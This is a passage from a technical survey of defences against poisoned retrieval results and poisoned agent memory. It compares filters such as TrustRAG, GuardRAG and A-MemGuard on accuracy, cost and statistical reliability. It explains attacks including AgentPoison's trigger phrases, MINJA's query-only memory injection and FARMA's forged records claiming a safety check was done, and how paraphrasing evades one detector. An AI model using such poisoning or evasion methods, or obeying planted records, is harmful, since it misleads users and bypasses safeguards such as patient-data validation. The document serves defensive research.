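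Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that make the system abstain without consulting the model's internal knowledge. One, which looks for unusual retrieval scores, stopped 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer when there was one poisoned passage. With five, it stopped none, presumably because no score stood out when planted passages filled the results. Abstaining also gives up any correct answer the model would have reached despite the attack.

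*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can detect contradictions in retrieved text and still act on the poisoned claims. The decision to abstain may therefore need to come from a fixed rule outside the model.

The system could also show the user both answers, with the source and date of each passage, or ask for another source. This preserves true updates that a filter might discard, but it takes the user time and helps only if the user can judge the sources. Private facts, such as a company's holiday policy, may appear in only one document, so a system that requires two independent sources could never answer questions about them. The system could instead accept that document because only the personnel department can edit it, provided there is a reliable record of who wrote what.

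## Losses without an attack, running costs and independent tests

An attacker poisons the results for a few questions, but a filter runs on every question. Even without an attack, it removes some legitimate passages, so the system loses some correct answers, and it adds time and computation.

### Honest passages removed by mistake

Zhou and colleagues ran the first stage of TrustRAG on results with no poisoned passages and measured how many it kept. The ranges cover three encoders:

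| Questions | Kept with the ROUGE-L check | Kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 74–88% | 51–53% |
| HotpotQA | 76–82% | 49–50% |
| MS-MARCO | 67–71% | 48–52% |

Without the check on word overlap, the filter always removes one of its two groups, so it loses about half of the passages. The check lets it keep both groups, but it still loses about 1.5 of every five passages on MS-MARCO.

The filter removes whole groups, so some questions lose much more than the average. If every removed group has at least two members, the loss on MS-MARCO with the BGE encoder implies that stage 1 removed honest passages on between 33% and 83% of clean questions. On NQ, the same calculation gives 12% to 31%.

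Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on three kinds of clean results, apparently with HotpotQA questions and Llama 2 13B:

| Clean results | Honest passages removed | Near-duplicates removed per question | Removed as a suspicious group, per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 | 90% |
| With near-identical copies of correct passages | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 | 90% |
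| With paraphrases of correct passages | 35.6% | 0.00 | 3.56 | 72% |

Removing near-identical copies did no harm, since one copy of each text stayed. Paraphrases passed the duplicate check and then formed a tight group, which GuardRAG removed. Accuracy fell by 18 points, too much to be explained by chance. The filter is the likely cause, because extra paraphrases of a correct passage should help a model. However, there is no result for the same passages without the defense to confirm this.

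GuardRAG removes more honest text when there is no attack than when there is one. It deletes at most one group of passages per question, and that group is usually the poisoned one under attack but always honest when nothing is poisoned. On HotpotQA, with five poisoned passages among the ten, it removed only 3% of the honest passages.

The cap on GuardRAG's distance threshold should limit this damage, but it may be too high. Jiao and colleagues derived it from an average distance of 0.877 between honest passages, whereas honest passages in their attack tests were only 0.65 to 0.68 apart. These figures come from different sets of results, so they need not match. With a cap of about 0.53, based on the smaller distances, GuardRAG would have kept the four honest passages about Macungie that it removed along with the planted ones.

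RAGDefender removes at least one passage from every single-passage question, although Kim and colleagues measured only small losses on clean questions.

### Why well-attested facts resemble an attack

The Macungie passages also show how similar honest text can be. Two of the honest ones describe the town as the second oldest borough in Lehigh County and a suburb of Allentown. They share 20 words in the same order, out of 32 in one passage and 24 in the other, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.71. The first two planted passages score 0.36. Both pairs exceed TrustRAG's threshold of 0.25, but by this measure the honest pair looks more like a coordinated attack than the planted pair does.

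Honest passages often resemble one another when many sources report the same fact. Encyclopedia articles on a town and its neighbours repeat the same sentence, and websites copy it from them. News agencies send one report to many newspapers, which may change the headline, shorten the text or rewrite the opening. A duplicate check catches the nearly identical copies. Like planted passages, the rewritten versions are close to the question and to one another, and they agree on the answer.

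The filters are therefore most likely to remove honest passages when the evidence for an answer is plentiful. This may not matter for an old and famous fact, because the model can probably answer from its training. It matters more for breaking news, since dozens of similar reports may appear about an event that happened after the model was trained. If the filter removes them, the model can't answer from either the reports or its training.

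Whether such losses are worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Let *L* be the accuracy a filter costs on clean questions, *G* the accuracy it restores on attacked ones, and *a* the share of questions under attack. The filter raises overall accuracy if

$$a>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

On HotpotQA with five poisoned passages, GuardRAG raised the accuracy of Llama 2 13B from 30% to 88%, a gain of 58 points. If it lowers accuracy on clean questions by 18 points, as it may where paraphrases are common, it raises overall accuracy only if attackers target more than 24% of questions. If the loss is 3 points, that threshold falls to about 5%. A false answer chosen by an attacker may be worse than an ordinary mistake. If it counts ten times as much, even a filter with an 18-point loss on clean questions does more good than harm once attackers target 3% of questions.

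### Accuracy on clean results

The full TrustRAG system usually loses no accuracy on clean results, even though its first stage removes honest passages. Zhou and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Questions | No passages | Ordinary RAG | Stage 1 only | Full TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | HotpotQA | 57% | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| Mistral Nemo | NQ | 70% | 69% | 66% | 69% |
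| Mistral Nemo | MS-MARCO | 70% | 82% | 79% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 38% | 71% | 70% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ | 70% | 71% | 65% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MS-MARCO | 75% | 79% | 81% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 64% | 82% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | NQ | 76% | 76% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | MS-MARCO | 80% | 81% | 77% | 89% |

Stage 1 alone lowers accuracy by about three points on average, while the full system raises it by about four. The improvement comes from the model's written statement of what it knows. When Zhou and colleagues removed that statement, Llama's clean accuracy fell to 64% on NQ, 67% on HotpotQA and 75% on MS-MARCO, below ordinary RAG on all three. Removing the clustering instead changed clean accuracy by one point.

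Answers from a model's memory and answers based on retrieved passages are wrong on partly different questions, so combining the two can be more accurate than using either alone. On NQ, Llama was right 70% of the time from memory and 71% with ordinary RAG. If these errors were independent, at least one of the two answers would be right on 91% of questions, so combining them could produce the 82% that TrustRAG reached.

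The NQ test could hardly have revealed any harm from losing passages, because the passages added almost nothing. Ordinary RAG scored within one point of the unaided score for all three models. Two other retrievers found more useful passages, which raised Mistral Nemo's accuracy on NQ to 79% and 77%. TrustRAG lowered it to 70% both times, the same as with no passages. The other two models lost at most two points with TrustRAG in these tests, and often gained.

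Longer replies may also explain part of TrustRAG's gain, because string matching is more likely to find the expected words in them. In the published example about *The O.C.*, the undefended model replied in one sentence, while TrustRAG wrote several lines assessing its sources.

The attention-based filter has no statement from memory to make up for its losses, but it can remove only one of ten passages. Choudhary and colleagues set its threshold low enough to accept some false alarms, reasoning that losing an honest passage rarely changes the answer when most of the others are honest. In their results, clean accuracy fell by about three to four points on each set of questions, averaged over five models. In their text, the drop for the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA is smaller, from 61.4% to 59.3%. The 59.3% almost exactly matches the result of picking the best of three settings separately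 for each model, which an operator could not do in advance.

### Time and computing

TrustRAG calls the language model three times per question instead of once. Zhou and colleagues timed 100 questions with Llama 3.1 8B on each data set:

| System | Model calls per question | Seconds for 100 questions | Compared with ordinary RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 1 | 8.9–9.6 | 1× |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 1 | 12.3–12.6 | 1.3–1.4× |
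| Astute RAG | 3 | 16.7–17.5 | 1.7–2.0× |
| TrustRAG, conflict resolution | 3 | 18.4–21.7 | 2.1–2.3× |
| RobustRAG | 11 | 107.7–107.9 | 11.2–12.1× |

Clustering adds only about 0.03 seconds per question. It is unclear whether the conflict-resolution row includes this time. If it doesn't, the complete system takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary RAG.

RobustRAG makes one call per passage and one for the final answer, so its 11 calls imply ten passages, although the other TrustRAG tests normally use five. With five, it would need six calls and probably take six or seven times as long as ordinary RAG. Running the passage calls in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

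Kim and colleagues report an average of 0.77 seconds for RAGDefender, running on an ordinary processor, and 9.55 seconds for RobustRAG. The comparison favours RAGDefender because its figure leaves out the time the model takes to answer, which users also have to wait for. The figure can't include that time, since it barely changes between a 7-billion-parameter model and one with 13 billion. RobustRAG's figure does seem to include its model calls, since it ranges from 2.3 seconds with Gemini to 23.4 with Llama 13B.

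RAGDefender needs no graphics processor, while RobustRAG used 15 to 34 gigabytes of graphics memory. Much of that memory holds the language model itself, so any system that runs the same model locally would need it even without a defence.

GuardRAG also filters without calling the language model. It used 408 tokens per question, against 1,476 for RobustRAG and 1,979 for ReliabilityRAG, partly because removing passages shortens the final prompt. This saves money when a provider charges by the token. However, GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds per question, while InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which passages are useful, took 1.6. Jiao and colleagues give no time for an undefended system, so it is unclear how much of the 7.7 seconds the filter adds.

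Running times from different papers can't be compared directly. RobustRAG took about 1 second per question on two H100 GPUs in the TrustRAG tests and 12 seconds on two RTX 4090s in the GuardRAG tests.

The attention-based filter needs extra computation that these figures don't cover. As published, its procedure measures attention once to sort the passages and again to decide whether to remove one, and the system then answers from those that remain. Closed models such as GPT-4o don't expose their attention weights, so Choudhary and colleagues ran Mistral 7B alongside GPT-4o and used Mistral's weights instead.

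### What other researchers found

*DenialRAG* retested TrustRAG against a single PoisonedRAG passage and measured an ASR of 47% to 54%, much higher than the 9% to 18% that TrustRAG's developers reported. Zhou and colleagues measured a similar ASR, 47% to 50%, with stage 1 alone. This suggests that the second stage contributed little in the retest, perhaps because of different prompts or settings. Confirming this would require running both versions on the same questions.

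RobustRAG has more outside results, mostly from researchers comparing it with a defence of their own. Zhou and colleagues tested it with five passages and Choudhary and colleagues with ten, both using its keyword version on NQ and one poisoned passage for the attack:

| Model | Passages | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, RobustRAG | ASR, no defence | ASR, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
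| GPT-4o | 5 | 76% | 45% | 39% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 61% | 60% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 71% | 61% | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 64% | 62% | 11% | 2% |

RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's clean accuracy by 31 points and stopped fewer than a third of the attacks in the first test, but lowered it by only about one point and stopped most of the attacks in the second. The number of passages probably explains much of the difference, because one poisoned passage can force a tie more easily among five than among ten. The tests also used different sources, with the ten passages coming from Google Search.

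Even similar set-ups give different results. Xiang and colleagues, who built RobustRAG, reported clean accuracy of 71% on RealtimeQA and 61% on NQ with Mistral 7B. Choudhary and colleagues measured 56% and 51% for the same defence, and 72% and 62% for the undefended model. Compared with the undefended scores, the developers' figures suggest almost no loss, while the outside figures suggest losses of 16 and 11 points. Tuning may explain the gap, since developers know which settings suit their method and researchers who use it as a baseline have less reason to tune it. The lower figures are the safer guide for a new deployment.

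### Ordinary errors in Reddit posts

RedditQA tests TrustRAG on questions paired with Reddit posts that contain factual mistakes not written by an attacker. An "attack" succeeds when the system repeats the mistake.

With Llama 3.1 8B, TrustRAG raised accuracy by 44.9 points but lowered the rate of repeated mistakes by only 31.9 points. If each reply is correct, a repeated mistake, or neither, then the share that were neither fell by 13 points. TrustRAG correctly answered some questions on which ordinary RAG had given neither the correct answer nor the repeated mistake. Those correct answers may well have come from the model's own knowledge, in which case the test contains many facts the model already knew.

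Clustering probably contributed little here, because people who make mistakes independently don't write groups of matching posts. This is a guess, since Zhou and colleagues report only the full system's result. The test is evidence that comparing passages with the model's knowledge works on naturally written text, which lacks the telltale wording of machine-written attacks.

### Small samples and string matching

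Jiao and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues used 100 questions per data set, and TrustRAG's whole-number percentages suggest the same. With *n* questions and a true rate of *p*, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way at the 95% confidence level, and an accuracy of 50% has a margin of about ten. An ASR of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The large effects of clustering on groups of poisoned passages are far outside these margins, but differences of two or three points between defences are within them.

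Repeating a test on the same questions helps only with randomness in the replies. Jiao and colleagues averaged three runs, but their main results list ASR and accuracy for each individual model as whole percentages. Averages of three different runs would often include thirds of a point, so the runs were probably almost identical, or the figures are rounded.

Scoring by string matching adds another error. In the GuardRAG and RAGDefender tests, a reply that gives the right answer and rejects the planted one counts both as correct and as a successful attack. Choudhary and colleagues count a reply as correct only if it leaves out the planted answer, so the same reply would count only as a successful attack. Both rules penalise a defence for telling the user about the conflict, though doing so may be the most helpful response.

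### Poison rates and older models

The tests also label the amount of poison differently. This table converts some of the labels, using NQ for RAGDefender:

| Tests of | Label | Poisoned passages | Honest passages | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 100% | up to 5 | the rest of 5 | up to 100% |
| TrustRAG | 80% | up to 4 | the rest of 5 | up to 80% |
| RAGDefender | 1× | 5 | 5 | 50% |
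| RAGDefender | 4× | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| GuardRAG | 5 poisoned | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Attention filter | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

A poisoning ratio of 1× differs from a poisoning rate of 100% because the ratio leaves the model five honest passages, while the rate may leave none. Even tests with the same share of poisoned passages can differ in how many honest ones they include. At 80% poisoned, a perfect filter would leave one honest passage in the TrustRAG test and five in the RAGDefender test.

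Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o. The newest in these four papers, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from 2025 and were tested only with GuardRAG switched on. Newer models may reject more poisoned passages without a filter, so adding one would help less but still remove as much honest text. Attackers may also use newer models to write more varied passages than those in the tests.

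The unpoisoned passages in the tests may be less alike than those in a live system. In the NQ tests by Kim and colleagues, for example, only one of the five unpoisoned passages answers the question. The clean tests of the three clustering filters also include no recent news event covered by many outlets, where the filters' losses could be greatest.

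## Consensus checks on an agent's stored records

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a database, a browser or an online shop. Many agents keep records of past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones before they start a new task. A poisoned record can mislead the agent much as a poisoned passage misleads a RAG system. A defence called A-MemGuard compares the retrieved records and drops those that are inconsistent with the rest.

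### Records that the agent writes itself

An agent writes most of its memory from its own work, whereas a document collection usually holds text by many outside authors. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for memory poisoning, describes the cycle with two formulas:

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t),\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

Before session *t*, the retriever ρ searches the memory left by the previous session for records $c_t$ that fit the user's request $x_t$. After the session, the update *U* adds what happened, $\tau_t$, to the memory. If a tool returned false text during the session, that text is part of $\tau_t$, so it can enter the memory and be retrieved in later sessions.

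A record typically contains a past request and the agent's reasoning steps. If the agent works with hospital data, the record may also contain the code it ran. The agent uses retrieved records as worked examples and tends to imitate them, so a poisoned record can change its actions as well as its answers. The model's internal knowledge offers less protection here because it is unlikely to include the checks a particular hospital requires before importing patient data.

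Genuine records of similar tasks also tend to be alike, so a clustering filter could delete the experience that the agent needs most.

### How poisoned records get in

Most defences for agent memory face one or both of two attacks. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can write a few records directly into the memory and that the user's request contains a particular phrase. The phrase moves the request's embedding into a region occupied by the planted records, so the retriever returns them. Requests without the phrase work almost as before.

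The attack needs very few records. Chen and colleagues planted 20 records among about 23,000 for a driving agent, four among 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and two among about 700 for EHRAgent, which answers questions about patient records. On average, the agents retrieved the planted records in 81% of cases, and the attack had its intended final effect in 63%.

Chen and colleagues count retrieval as successful only if every retrieved record is poisoned, and they conclude that RobustRAG could hardly help. However, they report 62% success with a single planted record, which fits that definition only if the agent retrieved one record. The formula they optimise requires just one poisoned record among those retrieved, so it is unclear how often every retrieved record was poisoned.

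The second attack, MINJA, needs no access to the memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can make requests that lead the agent itself to produce and store the poisoned reasoning. Injection worked 98.2% of the time, and the stored records then misdirected 76.8% of the targeted requests. In one version, the agent looked up a different patient from the one in the request. The attack assumes that all users share one memory. A private memory is harder to reach, although a poisoned tool result could still enter it.

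### Comparing lines of reasoning

Poisoned records can look harmless when a defence examines them one at a time. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of them. One of the paper's examples is a record that advises the agent to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which sounds reasonable but can do harm when such an email is fraudulent.

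A-MemGuard therefore compares what the records would lead the agent to do:

1. The system retrieves several records related to the request, four in the main tests.
2. For each record separately, a model works out a response to the request and condenses it into a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
3. A language model acting as judge marks each path as consistent or inconsistent with the request and the other paths.
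4. The system drops the records behind the inconsistent paths and stores those paths as "lessons" in a separate memory.
5. The agent makes a plan from the remaining records. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent receives the lesson as a warning and revises the plan.

In general form, the records that survive are

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{val}}=\{m_i\in\mathcal{M}_r : S(\hat\rho_i,\hat P)\le\tau\}$$

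Here $\mathcal{M}_r$ contains the retrieved records, $\hat\rho_i$ is the path from record $m_i$, $\hat P$ is the set of all paths, and $S$ measures how much one path differs from the others. In the main version, the judge's yes-or-no verdict replaces the score and the threshold $\tau$.

If three records about email lead to the path "unknown sender → check identity → reply" and a planted fourth leads to "urgent message → reply at once", the judge discards the fourth because its path diverges. The judge can also reject legitimate records. In a published example about societal security, it dropped the planted record and one of the three others, because that one dealt with political security.

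The judge's prompt also mentions safety, so it could reject a dangerous path even if every other path agreed with it. This wording seems to matter little, since removing it raised the ASR on EHRAgent only from 36% to 38%.

Wei and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with distance-based filters. Filtering paths by their distance from the average embedding let the planted record through every time, whatever the threshold. They also tried DBSCAN, which removed paths outside any dense group, though four paths give a clustering algorithm very little data. DBSCAN could keep the planted record out, but at those settings the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks was only about 40%.

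### What A-MemGuard achieved

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard against AgentPoison with two models and two retrievers, DPR and REALM. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without the defence and then with it. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

| Model and retriever | EHRAgent, retrieval stage | EHRAgent, final result | StrategyQA, retrieval stage | StrategyQA, final result |
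|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, DPR | 100% / 2% | 100% / 36% | 20% / 2% | 36% / 23% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% / 2% | 100% / 36% | 38% / 0% | 48% / 43% |
| GPT-4o mini, REALM | 100% / 2% | 100% / 13% | 25% / 6% | 28% / 18% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% | 32% / 18% | 54% / 34% |

The abstract of *A-MemGuard* claims a reduction of over 95%, and the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML repeats the claim. That figure matches the reduction at the retrieval stage on EHRAgent, but the reduction measured by the final result was 64% to 94% on EHRAgent and 11% to 36% on StrategyQA.

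The final results on StrategyQA may be weak evidence about the attack, because on a yes-or-no question an ordinary mistake looks the same as a successful attempt to reverse the answer. In three of the four set-ups, the attack success rate without a defence was within one percentage point of the agent's error rate on unattacked questions. With Llama and DPR, both rates were 48%.

The EHRAgent results are clearer, but the test was small. Almost all the percentages are multiples of 1/47, which suggests that the test used 47 questions. With that many questions, an ASR of 36% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

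For Llama with DPR on EHRAgent, retrieving more records lowered the final ASR, from 42% with two records to 36% with four, 28% with six and 4% with eight. AgentPoison usually plants two records in EHRAgent. If Wei and colleagues did the same, the planted records could make up half of four retrieved records but only a quarter of eight. An attacker could offset this by planting more.

Against MINJA, the defence lowered the average ASR from 67% to 26% for GPT-4o mini and from 63% to 23% for Llama. The result depended heavily on the word the attack targeted. For requests containing "patient", GPT-4o mini's ASR fell only from 80% to 70%.

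The lessons contributed less to security than the comparison did. Removing the lessons raised the final attack success rate on EHRAgent from 36% to 41%, while removing both the lessons and the comparison raised it to 71%. The lessons had a much larger effect on ordinary tasks, where accuracy was 64% with them and 38% without.

Wei and colleagues extracted relations between entities from benign and malicious records and found that the two sets shared less than 1%, which they present as evidence that poisoned reasoning stands out. But a language model can phrase the same relation in many ways, so two sets of benign records might also share very few. Wei and colleagues don't report how much benign sets overlap.

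### Effects on ordinary tasks and running time

Without an attack, A-MemGuard raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 6 to 14 points in three set-ups and lowered it by 5 in the fourth. On EHRAgent, it lowered accuracy by 12 and 10 points in two set-ups and changed it by less than two in the others. Wei and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, which is true on average but not for every set-up. Token use on EHRAgent roughly doubled, from 3,600 to 7,800.

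Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, compared A-MemGuard with their own defence and several simpler ones. MIND uses a small trained classifier. It compares a language model's internal state after reading a record with its state after reading the user's original request. These are averages over four models for AgentPoison on StrategyQA:

| Defence | ASR, retrieval stage | ASR, final result | Seconds per task |
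|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 55.9% | 23 |
| Small text classifier | 46.1% | 31.6% | 22 |
| Perplexity filter | 36.1% | 31.8% | 22 |
| A-MemGuard | 30.5% | 31.6% | 78 |
| MIND | 19.6% | 31.3% | 23 |

A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success at the retrieval stage by about a third, a much smaller reduction than its developers found on EHRAgent. Running with it also took more than three times as long as running with no defence. MIND did better at this stage, but its training data included AgentPoison attacks on StrategyQA, though with different trigger phrases.

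All four defences reached almost the same final ASR, even though the small classifier did not stop planted records at the retrieval stage. Something other than blocking those records must therefore explain most of the fall from 55.9%. This is another reason to distrust final results on StrategyQA.

### When forged records form the majority

Wei and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called FARMA that violates this assumption. It plants forged records of the agent's own reasoning, falsely showing that a required check has already taken place, and further forged records that cite the earlier ones as precedent. A hospital agent that trusts these records may import patient data without validating it.

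Karamchandani and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on all three agents, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on the hospital agent as well. The table gives the ASR:

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, each of three models | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Online shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

A-MemGuard made no difference on the hospital agent, whether it used a language model or a set of rules as the judge. The smaller reductions on the other two agents could be due to chance, with about 50 trials each. Those agents were less vulnerable even without a defence, probably because each decision also drew on other evidence, either two retrieved passages or three product listings.

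Two features of the test limit what can be concluded from the 100%. Karamchandani and colleagues describe A-MemGuard as comparing new entries with a clustered history, but the original compares reasoning paths from records retrieved for a request, so their version may behave differently. They also compare the attacked agent with one that has an empty memory, and do not say how many genuine records the attacked memory contained. If it contained none, every record the defence compared was forged, and no consensus check could have worked. The test would then not show how many forged records it takes to outweigh a real history.

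An attacker may still need only a few forged records to defeat a consensus check, because the forgeries must be a majority only among the records the agent retrieves. When the agent retrieves four records, three forged ones are enough if they match the request better than the genuine ones.

### Recognising forged records by their form

SENTINEL, the defence that Karamchandani and colleagues propose, examines each record before the agent stores it. Four of its five layers made no difference against FARMA. The fifth looks for five signs of forgery:

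- a source that doesn't fit the content
- a claim of more precedents than the memory contains
- many stock phrases typical of forged logs
- implausibly perfect success over many runs
- a suspicious format

Each sign $s_i$ scores between 0 and 1, and the layer rejects a record if

$$F=0.2\,(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5)>0.5$$

A record therefore needs at least three signs to fail. In Karamchandani and colleagues' example, one of FARMA's first forged records has exactly three. If the attacker removed any one of them, the score would be at most 0.4 and the record would pass.

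This helps explain why SENTINEL gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew its patterns and paraphrased the records. The list of stock phrases also came from FARMA's templates, so the low rates in the table partly measure how well the defence recognises texts it was built to recognise. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 benign records, which is encouraging for ordinary use.

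### Bad memories from true records

A memory can also mislead an agent even when every record in it is true. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of manipulating how a memory forms. Two involve false material, either in the memory itself or in the experiences behind it. A third extends true experiences to situations where they don't apply. The last two change only which true experiences the agent keeps, or the order in which it merges them into memory.

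Pan and colleagues tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, across 1,016 scenarios. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent behaved correctly both with no memory and with a clean memory. All five manipulations could change the agent's behaviour. The defences tested gave only partial protection, which varied with the kind of manipulation.

These results show that consensus checks are also limited by how an agent selects and merges its records. If someone influences which experiences the agent keeps, the remaining records can agree because conflicting ones were not kept. An agent may also merge many experiences into a single general rule. If that rule is the only record available to retrieve, a consensus check has nothing to compare it with and must either accept it unchecked or discard it.

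### A majority built over many sessions

A-MemGuard, like voting over documents, works in the attacker's favor once most of the material is poisoned. An attacker can build that majority more easily in an agent's memory, because they can add records over many sessions and the agent may add more itself.

An undefended agent might retrieve three genuine records and one planted one, follow the planted one, and store the result. A similar request may then retrieve two poisoned records, and soon three, which is a majority. Wei and colleagues saw such growth in undefended agents, where MINJA's injection success rose with each round of interaction.

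A-MemGuard can stop planted records from accumulating if it catches the first one. If an operator adds it after planted records have become the majority, the genuine reasoning path diverges from the consensus. The system would then drop the genuine record and store its reasoning as a mistake to avoid. Because a vote over documents stores no such lesson, only A-MemGuard's wrong verdict could influence later tasks this way.

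The same could happen without an attacker. If a hospital changes its import procedure, the first record that follows the new procedure will conflict with all the older ones. The older records are also weak evidence for one another, because the agent wrote many of them by imitating earlier examples.

The growth is hard to notice within a single session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the injection looks like a normal write and the later misuse like a normal read, so an audit has to compare sessions. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, argue that coordinated attacks leave signs in metadata, which defences that read only content miss. In a shared memory, an operator could count all records from one account as a single vote. This would not help with a private assistant, where every record may come from the same user's account.

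## Personal facts that have nothing to be compared with

A personal assistant's memory holds facts such as where its user lives, which bank she uses and what tone she prefers in her letters. Consistency checks have little to compare these facts with. She may mention a fact only once, so no other record supports or contradicts it, and the language model learned nothing about her in training. Her circumstances also change, so a new record that contradicts an old one is often true.

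Storage removes some of the remaining evidence. Many assistants don't keep whole conversations. Instead, a model extracts and rewrites the parts that seem worth remembering. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how coherent statements tied to named people or things tend to survive this process, while material that seems minor, unrelated or repetitive tends to disappear. A planted record that names a bank could therefore survive easily, while several honest remarks about the same fact may be reduced to one record, so a vote would have few records to count.

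### A payment account and a change of city

Suppose a freelance designer uses such an assistant. An attacker has used a web page that the assistant read to plant a false record of her preferred account for client payments. She has never told the assistant which account she uses, so the record contradicts nothing. When she asks for an invoice, the assistant retrieves the planted record and four genuine ones about the client, the job, her day rate and her usual layout.

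With only one planted record, there is no group for clustering to find. TrustRAG's first stage would probably keep all five records, since short notes on different subjects share little wording. GuardRAG ignores groups of fewer than three, and RAGDefender would remove the planted record only by chance.

Voting doesn't help either. The genuine records don't mention an account, so the planted account wins by one vote to zero, and a contradiction check finds nothing. If the model first answers from internal knowledge, it can only reply that it doesn't know. TrustRAG's prompt tells the model to drop specific answers that lack context, but a genuine note of a preference often lacks context too.

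Suppose the designer moves from Leeds to Bristol and tells the assistant. Five older records name Leeds, and the new one names Bristol. When she asks for a dentist near home, the assistant retrieves all six. Leeds wins the vote five to one, and it would keep winning until six records named Bristol. A-MemGuard might also store the reasoning from the correct Bristol record as a mistake to avoid.

Clustering could give the right answer by accident. If the five older records say in similar words that her home city is Leeds, they form a tight group, and a filter that removes this group leaves only the Bristol record. If they mention Leeds in passing, in notes about a gym or a school, the group may be too loose to remove, and the model receives all six records.

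| Check | Planted payment account | True change of city |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Probably keeps it | Keeps it, and may remove the older records |
| Voting | Accepts it, 1 to 0 | Rejects it, 5 to 1 |
| Internal knowledge | No effect | No effect |

The outcomes in the table don't depend on which record is true. They would be the same if the account were really hers and an attacker had invented the move. Always trusting the newest record would accept the real move but also the false account.

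### False statements in plain words

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted ordinary false statements in LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted record gives 15. The planted records made up 1.2% of the memory, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

A four-stage filter screened every record before storage and rejected none of the 360 planted ones. In another test, it caught 83% of hidden instructions and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. It missed the planted records because they contained no instructions or odd wording. To reject the record about playlists, a filter would need access to the user's actual number of playlists.

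In this attack, the false records could be compared with genuine ones in the memory, which held the right answers. But Karunanidhi planted three records per question, so if the user had mentioned her playlists once, the false number would win a vote by three to one.

*SMSR* (2026) proves that a filter cannot guarantee protection if it judges each record at retrieval from its content and the question alone, because an attacker can always write a relevant false record that passes. The paper concludes that a system must record provenance when it writes a memory. The proof does not cover filters that compare several records, but there is nothing to compare the designer's payment account with, so the argument still applies in practice.

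### A consistency check before storage

A different paper, also called *MemPoison* but with another subtitle, tests a consistency check on records that are about to enter memory. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, let this check use only the new record, its source and the current memory. It compares the new record *x* with each trusted record *m* and calculates a risk score:

$$r(x,m)=\min\big(1,\;0.45\,a+0.35\,s+0.20\,u\big)$$

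Here *a* measures how many words the two records share, *s* indicates a mismatch between details such as email addresses or web domains, and *u* indicates words such as "update", "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the record if its highest score exceeds 0.58.

The planted payment account would score close to zero, because no trusted record names an account. The designer's move would probably pass too. The paper does not list a city among the details for *s*, and word overlap alone can add at most 0.45. Even if the record contained a word such as "switch", the overlap would have to exceed 84% for the check to reject it. The check would therefore probably admit both records, including the planted one that it should reject.

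A genuine change of email address could be rejected more easily. The mismatch and the word "update" together give 0.55, so an overlap of about 7% is enough for rejection.

Gao and colleagues tested the check on 1,227 cases with ten models. The table gives the ASR, which they call the behavioural corruption rate:

| What the attacker plants | No defence | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| One record that directly overwrites a fact, preference, instruction or task state | 45.4% | 4.8% |
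| Several records that cause harm only in combination | 51.7% | 22.5% |
| One record that causes harm only in a certain situation | 76.7% | 27.8% |
| All cases | 62.6% | 20.1% |

The check stopped most direct overwriting, which it was designed for. Records that looked harmless when they arrived got through more often. The payment account resembles the last kind of attack, since it has no effect until the designer sends an invoice. The check still reduced the ASR for that kind by almost two thirds, perhaps because many of the planted records shared words with trusted records or gave addresses that conflicted with them. A record with no counterpart in memory would be harder to catch.

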